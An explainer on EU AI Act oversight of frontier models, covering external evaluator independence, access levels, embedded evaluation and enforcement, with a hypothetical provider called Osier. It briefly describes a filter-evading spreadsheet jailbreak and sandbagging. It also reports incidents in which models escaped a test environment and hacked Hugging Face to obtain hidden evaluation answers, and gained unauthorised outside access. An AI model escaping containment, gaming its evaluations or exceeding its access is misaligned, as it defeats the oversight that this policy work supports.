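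Falling below a risk tier does not exempt a model from outside evaluation. Osier's own tests put Osier 4 below the cyber tier, but the model is more capable than Osier 3, so outside evaluators still have to test its hacking skills. Their work is particularly useful here because Osier's decision depends on its own testers not having missed anything.

Outside evaluators must know the risk well and have experience testing models. They also need adequate information security and must agree to protect the provider's confidential information. To count as independent, they must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management.

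If the provider pays its evaluators, their financial independence is a matter of degree. Suppose a testing firm earns €2 million a year, of which €1.4 million comes from Osier. Losing Osier could close the firm, so its directors have a strong reason not to upset Osier. A university laboratory that gets 2% of its budget from Osier would risk much less by reporting a serious weakness. Operational independence can be just as hard to judge. Osier's outside biologists would have little of it if Osier's staff told them which attacks to try and how to rate the answers.

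### The AI Office's scoring system

The provider is the first to judge whether its evaluators are good and independent enough. The AI Office wants a more consistent method and is developing a system that scores evaluators on both points.

The AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had invited people with experience of evaluating systemic risks or a record of serious work on the subject. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part. Their feedback was positive, but they also raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied on 21 October in a report setting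 out its current views, which may change.

The system is for evaluators that providers engage. The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations or the panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office.

Independence is hard to score, as an existing standard shows. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. The rules don't cover recent jobs at the company, past consulting work or pending job offers. They require evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of their organisation, but don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. They are also lenient about family and friends, and they allow donors to have undisclosed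 stakes in AI companies.

The AI Office could close several of these gaps with longer disclosure forms and a waiting period between jobs. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to deal with, because a score for financial independence would not measure dependence on access. An evaluator who takes no money from Osier still needs Osier's permission to test the next model before release, and may soften a report to get it.

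Strict scoring could also make the second exception in Appendix 3.5 apply more often. If very few evaluators score well enough, more providers will be able to say truthfully that they searched and found nobody. The Office therefore has to consider how many qualified evaluators exist when it decides how strict the scoring should be.

### Three levels of access

Even an excellent evaluator will find little with only a chat window and a few days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't list what that includes, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

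| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What a tester can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Questions and answers, written reasoning, a helpful-only version, versions from earlier in training, and a way to switch filters off | System prompt, a list of safeguards, how the filters work and perform, and statements about internal results; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough upper limit on dangerous abilities |
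| 2. Grey-box | Fine-tuning, control over how the model chooses words, the probability of each word, and the filter's verdict on each message | Detailed descriptions of internal tests and of the model's settings; at least 20 business days | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, rare behaviour, and the places where a filter fails |
| 3. White-box | The model's internal activity, custom training methods, and the filters themselves for separate testing | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Hidden abilities, sandbagging and faults that don't show up in the model's answers |

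With the probabilities available at level 2, a tester can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer in a single run. A tester who can only ask questions may need hundreds of thousands of tries to see that answer once if it is very rare. The calculation only works for answers the tester has written out, so testers still need to search for other harmful answers.

Osier's spreadsheet jailbreak shows the difference between the levels. At level 1, an evaluator could get a dangerous answer, switch the filter off and on, and conclude that the filter had missed something. At level 2, the evaluator would also see that the filter had marked a large file as harmless. At level 3, the evaluator could run thousands of files through the filter alone and find the exact size at which it stopped reading.

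Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the Code's three standards for an appropriate measure: best practice, the state of the art, and something newer. They think level 1 might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and level 2 would suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities. They consider level 2 clearly within reach of the leading companies. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried level 3 on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures should in many cases match at least the state of the art. On that reading, Osier should normally plan on level 2 for a new top model.

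Providers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access, since evaluators could leak trade secrets, infer details of the model's design from its word probabilities, or misuse a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through an API or on site, so the parameters never leave the provider's servers. Giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging all their activity would reduce the risk further.

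The provider may also keep changing the model during the four weeks, so the evaluators may have tested something quite different from the release version. Osier can limit this risk by having them repeat their most important attacks on the final version.

### Testing after release

Outside testing continues once the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. Models that count as "similarly safe" under the Code are exempt.

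Under the measure, a signatory can't sue these evaluators or close their accounts in retaliation for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

That procedure may not let the signatory delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If a university team reports a new jailbreak to Osier on Monday 7 June 2027, the team can publish on 19 July, leaving aside public holidays, even if Osier has not finished fixing it.

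Osier could ask for more time if publishing the method would materially increase a systemic risk. It could often plausibly argue this for a biological jailbreak, so the time limit is weakest for the findings that matter most. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing the severity of the weakness on time and withholding the method.

The protection is also limited to evaluators the signatory has accepted, so someone who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account can't rely on it. And it doesn't clearly stop a provider from choosing other evaluators for its next model, which is the kind of pressure that worries Bak-Coleman.

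### Evaluators inside the company

Some risks are hard to assess from outside even with generous access to the model. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone else can test it, and an evaluator with an API account can't read the company's incident records or talk to its engineers.

*Embedded evaluation* is meant to solve this. Independent evaluators work with a provider over a long period and get access similar to an employee's. They can examine its internal models, systems and documents, and speak to its staff. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks for proposals on who should qualify, what they should see and what they may publish.

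The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions in a letter signed by more than a hundred people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. Evaluators would use the same tools and data as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and could speak to employees one to one.

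An embedded evaluator might have seen the product team ask to stop testing Osier 4 at 2,400 hours and the head of safety refuse. The AI Office could then compare Osier's written account of that decision with the evaluator's. But a provider has more to lose from a leak if the evaluator can see unreleased models and training data. The AI Office's call leaves open whether access should be continuous or for a fixed term, and who should settle a dispute if an evaluator wants to look at something outside the agreed scope.

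Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months can also become less independent, because they may come to like their colleagues, adopt their assumptions or hope for a job there. The letter's signatories would rule out evaluation organisations that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them, and would ban payment that depends on the findings. They also call for several organisations with different expertise at each company, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The AI Office is asking whether individual evaluators should rotate and observe a cooling-off period, which would reduce the risk from job offers. Some signatories lead organisations that could do this work, so they have an interest in more of it, though several of the conditions would restrict them too.

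The argument over publication is about who controls the redactions. Under the letter's conditions, a company could delay publication only for a limited time and could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. "Security" could cover a great deal in a report about jailbreaks. The AI Office therefore also asks how a report should indicate that something is missing and whether the missing part affects the conclusion. Readers could still judge the finding if Osier blacked out the size of file that defeated its filter, but not if it blacked out the number of dangerous answers.

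The letter's signatories want embedded evaluation to add to other outside scrutiny, not replace it. Embedded evaluation also still needs the company's agreement, whereas the AI Office can insist on an evaluation.

### How a case would run

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the Commission share enforcement. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models and acts through the AI Office. The Office's powers form a sequence, but it need not use all of them.

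Suppose that in September 2027 a company that builds on Osier 4 tells the AI Office that the model is answering dangerous questions about viruses. The Office could first hold what the Act calls a *structured dialogue*, in which officials and Osier discuss the problem informally.

Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the documentation that Osier was already required to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. At this stage Osier would hand over the logs of its biology test, the error rates of its judge and the results of the retest after the spreadsheet fix.

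If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

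Under **Article 93**, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern that the model creates a systemic risk for the EU. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. Osier could offer to repair its filter and pause biology answers in the meantime. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the case.

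**Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, Osier would face a maximum of €60 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

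A provider can be fined even if it has never released a dangerous model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that failing to answer a request, giving inaccurate information or withholding access to a model may itself lead to enforcement. Osier would therefore take a serious risk if it sent the Office its favourable results but left out the spreadsheet jailbreak. The risk also lasts a long time. In comments on the draft rules for these proceedings, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported a five-year limitation period.

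### Enforcement so far

The powers took effect just after two serious incidents. According to The Next Web, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to get the hidden answers to their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

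The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests as the first use of the new powers and lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects.

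More than 30 companies received requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic among them in an interview and mentioned several Chinese firms. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient.

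In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The inclusion of external evaluation suggests that the Office sees outside testing as something to check now, while its scoring system is still unfinished.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

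By late November, the news was still about questions to the companies rather than decisions against them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The October issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), describes criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and had given the work too few resources.

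### Does the Act apply inside the laboratory?

The two incidents also raised a legal question that affects every red team: whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The lawyers Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, and Article 2(6) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. If these exclusions cover a company's internal tests, the Commission could demand the results of a red-team exercise after release but would have little say over whether the company ran it safely.

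One reply is that Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks another company's servers is acting in the real world. The lawyers could answer that real-world testing means a planned trial, and nobody planned the escape. A stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. It would be odd for the Act to require adversarial testing before release but not cover the dangers of that testing.

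The answer may depend on which model escaped. The Commission counts versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so a provider that already had one version on sale would find it harder to argue that its test of another came before release. Before the incidents, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examined the related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The memorandum finds four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering them, then tests these against objections based on Articles 2(1), 2(6) and 2(8).

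Until a court or the Commission decides whether the Act applies, Osier has good reason to assume that it does. Its plan for Osier 4 includes 5,000 agent runs and a cyber test with real tools, so Osier isolates both from the internet and records how it does this. If an agent escaped anyway, Osier would also need those records to show that it had not been negligent.

### Can the AI Office test what it is told?

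The main concern about the AI Office is that it depends on providers for most of what it knows. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively.

The Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An Osier employee who knew that managers had deleted failed tests could report it directly to the Office. These channels work only if someone notices a problem and is willing to report it, so they are better at exposing deliberate concealment than honest mistakes.

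Access to the models is another difficulty. A provider that withholds access now risks a fine, but it can still delay access without refusing it, for example by negotiating over security. If the request takes a month, the evaluation another and the arguments over the results two more, the provider may have replaced the model before the case ends. The case would still be useful if the next model had the same filters and Framework.

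Critics also doubt that the Office has enough people who can test an advanced model. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for this work, can hire independent experts and can consult the scientific panel, which first met in person on 23 November. But a biologist who is good at testing models probably also has job offers from the providers. The Future of Life Institute recommended stronger independence and competence criteria for the experts the Commission appoints, but these would leave fewer people to choose from, as they would for the providers' own evaluators.

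The Office can check a provider's red-teaming without repeating all of it. Repeating the 3,000 hours spent on Osier 4 would be far too expensive, but officials could choose 3,000 of the 9,200 logged conversations at random and replay the attacks against the released model. Osier reported 47 useful answers in 9,200 attempts, so the Office should expect about 15. If it got 40, Osier would have to explain whether the model, the filter or the grading had changed. Officials could also try all 400 variations of the spreadsheet attack in an afternoon.

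Replaying old attacks can show that a record is accurate, but not that Osier's testers were good enough to find the worst weakness. To check that, the Office needs skilled people to try new attacks, and it should have them test claims where a single result could overturn the provider's case, such as Osier's cyber claim. If the Office's experts built better tools and measured 4.5 hours on the hacking challenges instead of Osier's three, Osier's justification for releasing the model would fail under the conditions Osier itself stated.
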